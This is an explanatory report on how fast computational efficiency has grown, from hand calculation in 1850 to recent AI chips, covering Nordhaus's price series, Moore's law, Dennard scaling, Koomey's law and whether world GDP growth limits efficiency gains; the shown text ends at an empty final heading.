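# How fast computational efficiency has grown, and whether world GDP growth limits it

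## What computational efficiency is and how its growth is measured

Computational efficiency is the amount of useful computing that a given amount of money, energy or processing yields. It has risen enormously since the first electronic computers because hardware improved and people found better methods of calculation. The best-known part of that rise is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, first described the trend in 1965. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), the trend has held for more than fifty years, and the energy needed for a given amount of computing has halved about every 1.5 years for about sixty years.

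A transistor count matters to a computer's user only through its effects on things like speed and cost, which efficiency measures more directly. Efficiency is some output divided by the resource used to produce it. Both need to be specified, because the choice of output and resource changes the growth rate, sometimes by a lot. Four versions of the measure are in common use.

### Four measures

Operations per dollar is the measure most relevant to someone buying hardware. An operation here usually means a floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The research group Epoch AI tracks this measure for AI chips by adding up the peak speed of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what the buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so Epoch first multiplies each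 chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The result rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

Strictly, this measure is speed per dollar, or price-performance. Converting it to operations per dollar requires assuming how long the chip will run. If it runs continuously at peak speed for four years, a dollar of late-2025 hardware buys roughly 2 × 10^19 operations on 8-bit numbers. That estimate excludes the cost of electricity, and real workloads can run well below peak speed.

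Operations per joule measures efficiency by energy instead of money. In the June 2026 edition of the Green500, an energy-efficiency ranking published by TOP500 (2026), the French supercomputer ROMEO-2025 placed second with 70.91 gigaflops per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so this is about 71 billion operations per joule. A faster machine can be less efficient. China's LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the world, is more than two hundred times as fast as ROMEO-2025, but its speed and power draw, as given in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), work out to only 52 billion operations per joule. The American El Capitan comes to about 61 billion. All of these figures count operations on 64-bit numbers, so they are not directly comparable with figures for AI chips, which mostly work on shorter numbers.

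Both of these measures treat every operation as equally useful, so they miss the gains from better algorithms, which reach the same answer in fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency captures those gains. It is the reciprocal of the number of operations needed to reach a fixed result. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithmic progress in computer vision had run at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, meaning that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The estimate is uncertain, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 1.8 to 6. Epoch AI later used the 0.4 figure in a forecasting model.

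The last measure is the price in dollars of a fixed result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected current and past prices for running language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This measure is the broadest of the four and the hardest to interpret. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms lower the price, but so does a price war between sellers, which has nothing to do with technical efficiency.

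If sellers' margins stay put, the measures fit together in a simple way:

dollars for a fixed result = operations needed × dollars per operation

So a price for a fixed result can fall much faster than the price of an operation, with no contradiction between the two.

### More efficient computing and more computing

The total quantity of computing in use differs from all of these because it also grows when people buy more machines, and in AI they have bought a great many.

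According to the dashboard in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. In the quarterly sales data behind the second figure, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while quarterly spending on the chips covered rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Together, these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three quarters of that growth.

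Growth in training compute, the number of operations used to train an AI model, also overstates growth in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 shows that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is close to the figure for chips. The rest of the growth comes from developers paying for more chips and running them for longer.

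### Growth rates and how to convert them

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. For an efficiency E, the formula is

E(t) = E(0) × e^(gt)

where t is time in years, e is the constant 2.718..., and g is the log growth rate. To find g from two measurements, take the natural logarithm of their ratio and divide by the number of years between them. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Dividing g by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, turns it into orders of magnitude per year. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, and g fixes its slope.

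| Growth | Log growth rate g, per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Total growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.03 | 23 years | 0.013 | 1.34 times |
| Doubling every two years | 0.35 | 2 years | 0.15 | 32 times |
| 3 times a year | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 59,000 times |
| 10 times a year | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 10 billion times |

When growth is slow, g is nearly the same as the ordinary percentage, but the gap widens as growth speeds up. Epoch's figure of 49% a year for chips is a g of 0.40, and tripling each year, or 200% growth, is a g of 1.10.

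g is convenient mainly because log growth rates add when two quantities are multiplied. Suppose the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, while the number needed for some result falls by a factor of three each year. The number of results a dollar buys then has a log growth rate of 0.35 + 1.10 = 1.45 per year, which means it multiplies by a bit over 4 each year.

A single g can hide a very uneven record. Epoch's 49% is the slope of the best straight line through the logarithms of twelve quarterly values, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Use only the first and last quarters and the answer is about 40%. Inside the period, Epoch AI found growth of 6% a year up to mid-2024 and then something like a doubling each year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The choice of chip matters even more than the choice of dates. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's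 TPU v6e offered about 18 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip for the Chinese market. At 49% a year, 18-fold is seven years of progress. (Part of the gap is an artefact, since Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.)

The word "exponent" can mislead because it is used in two ways. In e^(gt), the exponent contains time, and g is a rate per year. In a power law, y = a × x^b, the exponent b is a plain number that relates two quantities, and the growth rate of y depends on both b and the growth rate of x. If efficiency rose as the square root of research spending, for example, b would be 0.5. Efficiency would then grow at 0.015 a year if spending grew at 0.03 a year, and at 0.5 a year if spending grew at 1 a year.

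Power laws can also involve time directly. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, discusses a power law that David Roodman fitted to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Under that curve, the growth rate keeps rising and output goes to infinity by 2047, whereas an exponential stays finite at every date, however large g is.

### World GDP growth

World GDP is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts its growth at 2.8% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and an estimated 2.9% in 2025. When it announced those figures, the World Bank (2026) forecast 2.8% for 2027 and said this was 0.4 percentage points below the 2010s average, which implies an average of about 3.2% for that decade.

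The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the other main source, reports somewhat higher growth. Its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives an average of 3.7% for 2000–2019 and about 3.4% for 2024–25. Much of the difference probably comes from how countries are weighted. The World Bank's headline series weights them by GDP at market exchange rates. The Bank also publishes a version with purchasing-power weights, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. This gives those countries, which are mostly growing faster, a larger share of the total. That version shows growth of 3.2%, 3.4% and 3.5% for 2023 to 2025, much closer to the IMF's figures. The IMF's October outlook also has 3.5% for 2025, as reported in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

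Growth of 2.8% gives a g of 0.028 and growth of 3.7% gives a g of 0.036, so g is about 0.03 whichever series is used. This figure applies only to recent history. In the long-run estimates that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900.

### Two claims about the growth of efficiency

One claim is that computational efficiency grows exponentially with a small exponent. This means that g stays roughly constant over time and that g is small, and either could be true without the other. The size of g depends on the unit of time. If efficiency doubles every two years, g is 0.35 per year but 0.029 per month, and the monthly figure is close to the figure for annual GDP growth. To test the claim fairly, this report measures g per year and counts it as small if it is close to the log growth rate of world GDP, which is about 0.03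 per year.

The other claim is that the growth of the world economy, at about 3% a year, sets a ceiling on the growth of computational efficiency. Anyone can put two growth rates next to each other, but a ceiling needs some reason why the one should hold down the other, and GDP is a total while efficiency is a ratio. The claim could mean at least three things:

- (a) Computing efficiency has in fact grown no faster than world GDP. This is a statement about the historical record, and any of the four measures can test it.
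- (b) The economic value of each operation cannot outgrow GDP. This concerns the dollars of benefit that come out of an operation, whereas operations per dollar concerns the dollars that go in.
- (c) The money and the researchers that go into improving efficiency cannot outgrow GDP for long. This is a limit on the inputs to progress. How tightly it would limit efficiency itself depends on how much improvement each unit of research brings.

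## The cost of a calculation from 1850 to the 2020s

The longest record of computing efficiency starts with clerks adding figures by hand. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the cost of calculation by those clerks with the cost on mechanical calculators, mainframes and the personal computers of 2006. The series helps test whether efficiency has outgrown the economy because it reaches back to a time when calculation improved slowly.

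### How Nordhaus built one price series

Nordhaus found usable price and performance figures for 253 devices. He measured computing power relative to hand calculation, with a power of one for someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. In a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, a clerk with an adding machine worked about six times as fast as the same clerk without one. An abacus champion had a power of about four and a half, though an ordinary abacus user probably gained little over pencil and paper. The VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, had a power of about 150 million.

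Hand calculation is a sensible baseline because calculating machines were rare. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made only about 1,500 by 1890. By 1920 the total was about 910,000.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chained several together. If one machine has a score on both an old test and a new one, the ratio of the two scores converts every other result on the new test to the old scale. The earliest measure is the time needed for an addition. The next ones are formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles. One of these, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, treats computing power as information delivered per second and gives addition seven times the weight of multiplication. For recent decades Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs. The main ones come from an industry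 body called SPEC, and their 2000 version included chess, file compression and a simulation of quantum physics.

Small errors at each link of the chained index could add up to a large error over a trillion-fold range. As a check, Nordhaus's colleague Ray Fair timed arithmetic on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell. A trillion additions took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications took 60 seconds. Under Moravec's formula, these results make the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. That difference is minor over such a large range, although the check covers only arithmetic.

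To calculate each machine's hourly cost, Nordhaus took 10% of its price a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread the total over 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. So a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating costs. Because he used the same percentages throughout, they affect the level of the series much more than its slope.

### From 1850 to 2006

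Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. The number of calculations a dollar could buy therefore grew at an average log rate of 0.19 per year, roughly six times the rate of world GDP growth in recent decades. Because wages rose faster than other prices, the price of a calculation relative to wages fell by a factor of about 73 trillion.

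The table gives Nordhaus's median cost, in 2006 dollars, of the work a clerk could do by hand in a million seconds, or 278 hours.

| Period | Median cost (2006 dollars) | Log decline per year from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 458 | |
| Late 19th century | 146 | 0.038 |
| 1900–1939 | 92 | 0.011 |
| 1940s | 26 | 0.053 |
| 1950s | 0.76 | 0.389 |
| 1960s | 0.034 | 0.427 |
| 1970s | 0.00059 | 0.311 |
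| 1980s | 0.000047 | 0.288 |
| 1990s | 2.1 × 10^-8 | 0.742 |
| 2000–2006 | 1.4 × 10^-10 | 0.606 |

(The paper has $76.40 for the 1950s. This must be a misprint for $0.76, because the paper's own growth rates only work with the smaller number.)

Nordhaus puts the gains before the 1940s at around 3% a year, which he judged was probably close to the average for the whole economy. Between hand calculation and 1900–1939, the median cost fell only fivefold, or about 2.2% a year. Speed rose by about 4% a year over the same period, and cost relative to wages fell by about 3%, so 3% is a fair average of the three measures. But the figure is uncertain. Nordhaus also fitted a trend line to the prices of 235 machines, allowing the slope to change every ten years from 1945, and found a decline of just 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0. That estimate is statistically consistent with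 both no decline and a decline of 2.2% a year.

Calculation plausibly improved about as fast as the economy before the 1940s, but this is not well established. Nordhaus collected performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compares several long series, describes growth before the 1940s as "ambiguous and small", yet one of its series rises tenfold in about 20 years, a log growth rate of 0.12 per year.

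The change in the 1940s is much clearer. The break in trend fits best at 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well, and it coincides with the move from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs. The cost of a computation fell at a log rate of 0.37 a year from 1945 to 1980 and 0.64 a year after 1980. This means a dollar bought about 45% more computing each year in the first period and 90% more in the second, so the time for computing per dollar to double fell from 1.9 years to 1.1.

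Progress within those periods was uneven. Nordhaus singles out the 1970s as slow, with a rate of 0.22, though in the fitted trend that rate belongs to 1975–1985. Even at that rate, efficiency doubled about every three years. The slowdown narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in the medians it is milder and begins earlier. Nordhaus left its timing and cause as open questions. Growth was fastest in the next decade, 1985–1995, at 0.74.

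Other long series show a similar pace since the 1940s. In the series AI Impacts compares, instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years, a log growth rate of 0.41 to 0.46 a year. Nordhaus's average since 1945 is 0.45. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the compilers of these series drew on some of the same lists of old machines. The growth rate also depends on the unit used. One series that counts floating-point operations grew tenfold only every 7.7 years, a rate of 0.30.

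### Coyle and Hampton's extension to 2022

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They kept his assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use, but used the price of the processor alone instead of the whole computer. To measure performance, they linked scores from three generations of SPEC benchmarks. For example, a Cisco server scored 83 on one of the 2006 tests and 9.86 on its 2017 successor, so they multiplied every 2017 score on that test by 83/9.86, or about 8.4. SPEC warns that no formula converts scores between versions for all machines, since a machine that does well on the old programs may do less well on the new ones.

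SPEC tests integer work, such as databases and word processing, separately from floating-point work, such as weather forecasting. Each type has a speed score, for how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a rate score, for how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Having several cores, which are processing units that work side by side, raises a chip's rate score more than its speed score.

The results are easy to misread because the regressions use base-10 logarithms. The paper's 1.4% annual decline in processor costs is a decline of 0.014 orders of magnitude a year, which means computing per dollar grows by 3.3% a year. The table converts the main results to ordinary percentages.

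| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Integer, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating point, rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating point, speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average of the four | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| Graphics processors | | 39% (from 2006) | 21% |
| Official US index for semiconductor devices | 6% | 5% | 3% |

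The two series give different growth rates for overlapping periods. Nordhaus's log growth rate for 1995–2006 is 0.61, while Coyle and Hampton's average for 2000–2005 is 0.45. Their rate scores alone give 0.59, so the choice of tests explains much of the gap.

Of the averages for ordinary processors, only the 3% for 2015–2022 is close to the growth of world GDP, and it depends heavily on one benchmark, floating-point speed, on which the cost of a computation *rose* by about 15% a year. Without that test, the average gain is about 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work pushed up the price of chips with good floating-point performance, and that pandemic shortages added to it. Their performance data support an explanation based on prices. In the larger set of machines they used to measure speed alone, scores on this test still rose by about 14% a year after 2015, so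 the chips with price data must have become much more expensive. SPEC results come mainly from high-end servers, and a shift towards more expensive models in the sample could produce the same pattern.

The 3% also depends on where the periods begin and end. Coyle and Hampton put one break at 2005, soon after smaller transistors stopped bringing faster chips at no cost in power, and the other at 2015, mostly for even spacing. They then tried breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017 instead. With those, the average cost is roughly flat between 2013 and 2017 and then falls again, at a rate equal to a gain of 16% a year up to 2022. So ordinary processors seem to have had a few bad years, followed by a partial recovery, which is rather different from settling down to 3%. (The date of the slowdown is itself unsettled. The journal version, Coyle and Hampton's *21st century progress in computing* (2023), has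 it starting in 2010, whereas the working paper has the mid-2010s.)

Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel and have become the standard hardware for AI. In the main results, their rate of improvement fell from 39% a year to 21%, a smaller slowdown than for ordinary processors. But with the later set of breaks, they improved by 15% a year after 2017, slightly less than ordinary processors did.

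Combining the gains for the two kinds of chip requires knowing how much computing each one does, and Coyle and Hampton had no direct data on that. The combined gain for 2015–2022 is 4% a year if GPUs supplied 5% of computing by 2022, and 21% a year if they supplied half.

### What a price per calculation misses

Nordhaus thinks the series, if anything, understates the fall in cost, because computing tasks have changed. An adding machine of 1900 could not have run a physics simulation at any price, so a price index based on the tasks of 2006 would have fallen even faster than one based on addition.

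Benchmarks also give their programs equal weight, regardless of how much people use each one. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months in 1998–1999. Performance per dollar improved at a log rate of 0.24 a year on one and 0.38 on the other, and nobody could explain the difference. From 1992 to 2002, a benchmark designed for personal computers gave a rate of 0.52, compared with 0.62 in the main series. These differences are large, but the slower rate in each comparison is still far above the growth rate of GDP.

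The series also omits most software progress. Nordhaus did not include the cost of software or its contribution, and every machine does the same fixed work in a benchmark, so better algorithms don't change the series.

A bias in the other direction arises because a computer's price covers much besides calculation. For example, an $809 desktop that Dell sold in late 2005 contained a $218 processor. Nordhaus found that if calculation's share of a computer's value had fallen from 100% in 1965 to 25% in 2005, excluding the rest would raise the annual price decline from 45% to 48%, so this bias is small.

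Official price indexes differ from these series far more than the benchmarks differ from one another. For 1969–2004, the main US index for computers and peripherals fell at a rate of 0.187 a year relative to general prices, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell at 0.507 a year over nearly the same period. Compounded continuously over 35 years, the first rate gives a gain of about 700-fold and the second about 50 million-fold. Statisticians usually build such indexes by putting a value on a computer's features, such as memory and disk size, and when Nordhaus wrote, the US indexes contained no direct measure of performance.

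The discrepancy continued after 2000. *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) reports that computing on ordinary processors became between 10 and 1,000 times cheaper in two decades, depending on the test, while the official semiconductor index fell by only a factor of three. That index implies that efficiency has grown at 3% to 6% a year since 2000, not far from the pace of GDP, but it is a poor guide to the cost of computing because it covers a mixed category of devices and parts, including wafers and heat sinks. Another official index, for semiconductors and related devices, fell at about 0.5 a year over 1990–2004.

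### Since 2022

The same series does not seem to continue beyond 2022. The nearest substitutes cover only AI chips and use manufacturers' quoted peak speeds instead of benchmark results. One of these, from Epoch AI, puts growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year for 2023–2025. Epoch AI's data also show that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, cost about 5.5 times as much after inflation as the P100 did in 2016 and had about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or again about 49% a year.

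*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 68.7% a year and launch prices by 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew by about 37% a year, or somewhat more after inflation. Chips before 2016 had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so the paper uses their 32-bit speed instead. Per dollar, the rate at which data can move between the chip and its memory grew by only 5.6% a year, so programs that spend most of their time moving data will have gained less.

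The rate of improvement also depends on how many bits are used for each number. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that the price of 16-bit computing on data-centre GPUs falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 43% more each year. If each new low-precision format is counted as it arrives, the price falls by 41% a year and a dollar buys about 69% more. Shorter numbers are good enough for much AI work, but operations on them are less precise, so the higher figure partly reflects a loss of precision.

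Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) counts only the purchase price, as Epoch AI does, and leaves out electricity and cooling. Nordhaus's older series also included operating costs.

US consumer prices for computers rose by nearly 10% in the year to September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026). General inflation was an estimated 3.7%, so computers became about 6% more expensive in real terms. The main cause appears to be a shortage of memory chips, as new data centres bought up the supply. In The Straits Times' *AI has become latest US inflation problem*, a Baltimore computer dealer says that memory that had cost $100 six months earlier was selling for $300. Higher hardware prices reduce efficiency per dollar even when the chips are as good as before, but this one-year rise is a small reversal, since the cost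 of a calculation had fallen by a third or more in most years since 1945.

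## How chips gained efficiency: transistors, energy and specialised processors

Since the 1960s, computing has become cheaper largely because manufacturers have put more and smaller transistors on each chip. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern processor does arithmetic by turning billions of them on and off. Until about 2005, making transistors smaller also made them cheaper, faster and less demanding of power. Since then, shrinking them has brought smaller benefits, and more of the gain has come from redesigning processors for particular kinds of work.

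### Moore's law

Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) was mainly about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. So at any given time, some number of components per chip minimises the cost of each one. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and thought it had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

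Moore's law is therefore about the number of components on an economical chip, not speed. Moore also forecast that a component would cost a tenth as much to make in 1970 as in 1965. This is a log rate of 0.46 a year, compared with 0.69 for a yearly doubling of the component count. The cost forecast is closer to a measure of efficiency, and its rate is very near the 0.45 a year that Nordhaus found for the price of computing since 1945.

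Ten years later, the yearly doubling had roughly held. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three parts:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Log growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 0.19 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 0.22 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 0.29 |
| Components per chip | about 65,000 | 0.69 |

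Cleverness meant packing components more tightly by giving less of the chip's surface to wiring and insulation. It had contributed the most, but Moore thought it was nearly used up, because the densest memory chip of 1975 left room for at most another factor of four. Growth from larger chips and finer lines alone is 0.40 a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version of the law people usually quote.

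The other common version, a doubling every 18 months, comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was describing chip performance. Performance then rose faster than the number of components because each component was also getting faster.

### Dennard scaling

If every transistor kept using the same power, a chip with twice as many transistors would give off twice the heat. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out rules for avoiding this. The main one is to reduce the voltage in the same proportion as the transistor's dimensions.

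The reason this works is that switching a circuit means charging or discharging a small capacitance, and the energy needed is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. The power used per unit of chip area is then proportional to

N × C × V² × F

where N is the number of logic gates per unit area (a gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical step), C is the capacitance each gate has to drive, V is the supply voltage and F is the clock rate, or the number of steps per second.

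The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through one generation of shrinking, in which all dimensions and voltages fall by a factor κ, typically 1.4:

- Each gate takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so N rises by κ², which is about 2.
- The wires are shorter, so C falls to 1/κ.
- V² falls to 1/κ².
- Gates respond faster, so F can rise by κ.

Multiplying these together gives κ² × 1/κ × 1/κ² × κ = 1. The new chip has twice as many gates, each working 1.4 times as fast, and gives off the same heat per unit area. The energy per switch, C × V², falls to 1/κ³ of its previous value, so a joule powers about 2.8 times as many switches.

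Manufacturers never followed the scaling rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, traces how the rules were applied to microprocessors up to the mid-2000s. The industry kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. It could do this because it had just moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power of the one it replaced. Voltage then fell in proportion to transistor size. Even so, power per unit area rose 30-fold, mainly because designers roughly doubled the clock rate each generation, when the rules allowed only a 1.4-fold increase. They did this partly by dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps.

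Leakage ended Dennard scaling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below it. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers must also lower the threshold, which increases leakage exponentially. An example from Horowitz and colleagues implies that leakage rises about tenfold for every 80-millivolt drop in the threshold. They give about 180 millivolts as the best threshold for a fast circuit of the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004. Dividing that by 1.4 would lower it by about 50 millivolts and multiply each transistor's leakage current by more than four. Leakage power in a well-optimised chip was already about 30% of switching power. How steeply leakage rises as the threshold falls depends on temperature, not transistor size, so further shrinking could not solve the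 problem.

With the voltage no longer falling, the product above exceeds 1. Power per unit area doubles each generation if the clock rate still rises by κ, and rises 1.4-fold even if the clock rate stays constant. So designers stopped raising clock rates, which had risen from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000 and then settled at around 3.5 gigahertz.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the growing number of transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This is right about the first three decades. But transistor counts have kept rising for some twenty years since the voltage stopped falling, so Moore's law depends on Dennard scaling less strictly than the word "necessary" suggests. Manufacturers accepted hotter chips and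 slower clocks than Dennard scaling would have given, and a single AI chip now draws about 1,000 watts.

### Koomey's law

Energy efficiency shows the same break. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years since ENIAC, an electronic computer announced in 1946. This trend, which became known as Koomey's law, began well before the microchip. Koomey explains in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that efficiency grew faster than average in the vacuum tube era and during the switch to transistors, and more slowly while computers used separately packaged transistors.

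Koomey and Samuel Naffziger revisited the data in 2016 and found that, after 2000, the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years. In Electronic Design, they describe this as a slowdown from 100-fold growth per decade to 16-fold. Those figures use doubling times rounded to 1.5 and 2.5 years; the unrounded times give 83-fold and 14-fold. A later study of supercomputers, *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023.

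The table sets these measurements beside what the switching formula predicts if a new generation of transistors arrives every two years.

| Operations per joule | Doubling time | Gain per year | Log growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, voltage falls with size | 1.3 years | 68% | 0.52 |
| Measured, 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 56% | 0.44 |
| Measured, after 2000 | 2.6 years | 31% | 0.27 |
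| Measured, best supercomputers, 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 35% | 0.30 |
| Formula, voltage fixed | 4 years | 19% | 0.17 |

Shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would have raised efficiency by only 19% a year. Voltages fell slightly after 2005, but much of the difference between 19% and the measured 31% to 35% must have come from better design. Even 19% is about six times the growth rate of world GDP.

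All of these figures describe a computer working at full output. Most personal computers are idle most of the time, so switching off unused parts can save more energy than making the arithmetic more efficient. The chip maker AMD reported that the efficiency of its laptop processors improved 31.7-fold between 2014 and 2020, doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that AMD had beaten its 25-fold target.

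### Getting more from each transistor

Once clock rates stalled, designers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. They first put several cores on one chip. Two cores running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that making a simple circuit slightly faster takes about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

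Extra cores only help with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the whole program more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. A word processor gains little from a hundred cores. Drawing an image is much easier to divide because the same calculation applies to millions of points, so graphics processors have thousands of small arithmetic units. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, suit the same hardware because running them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices.

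Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, take specialisation further. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy fetching instructions and moving numbers around. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications but involves only 32 input numbers, so a circuit that handles the whole block with one instruction can fetch each number once and use it four times. This saves a lot of energy in AI, though such a unit is useless for most programs.

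AI chips also gain speed by representing numbers with fewer bits. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and those two or three halvings raise throughput roughly four to eight times. Little further gain remains, because a number needs at least one bit and accuracy suffers long before that.

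Earlier work from Epoch AI found that the speed of graphics processors rose by about 20% a year without matrix units or shorter numbers. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also from Epoch AI, Rahman measured growth of 36% a year for AI hardware on 16-bit numbers, with further gains from matrix units and special number formats. Epoch AI's current estimate is 60% a year per chip since 2015. The three figures cover different chips and years, but they suggest that specialisation has contributed at least as much as faster general-purpose circuitry.

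Packaging, the way manufacturers house and connect pieces of silicon, has become important for similar reasons. Moving data over a longer wire takes more energy because capacitance grows with length. AI chips therefore sit in the same package as their high-bandwidth memory, which is fast but is also their most expensive component. Packaging also lets a designer join two pieces of silicon that together would be too large to make as a single piece.

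### One chip generation, taken apart

An advertised gain can combine these sources of improvement. When Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024, it claimed five times the performance of its earlier Hopper chips for running AI models. That figure compared 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell with 8-bit arithmetic on Hopper. With 8-bit arithmetic on both, Nvidia claimed 2.5 times the performance.

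Shorter numbers account for a factor of two, or 43% of the advertised gain on a logarithmic scale. Packaging accounts for another factor of about two, also 43%, because Blackwell joins two large pieces of silicon where Hopper's H100 has one. Everything else, including better transistors, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25, or 14%. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 (208 billion against 80 billion), so the 8-bit work per transistor hardly changed.

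Energy efficiency improved less than speed. The fastest version of Blackwell in that announcement draws up to 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. It therefore performs only about 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100.

The gain from 4-bit numbers is real if an AI model works as well with them as with 8-bit ones, because its owner then gets twice as much use from the chip. But a buyer who needs 8 bits gets half of the advertised improvement, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that the number of bits will keep halving. Epoch AI's price series avoids this problem by adjusting for the number of bits. In that series, at the end of 2024, Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, offered 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

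### Recent trends in AI chips

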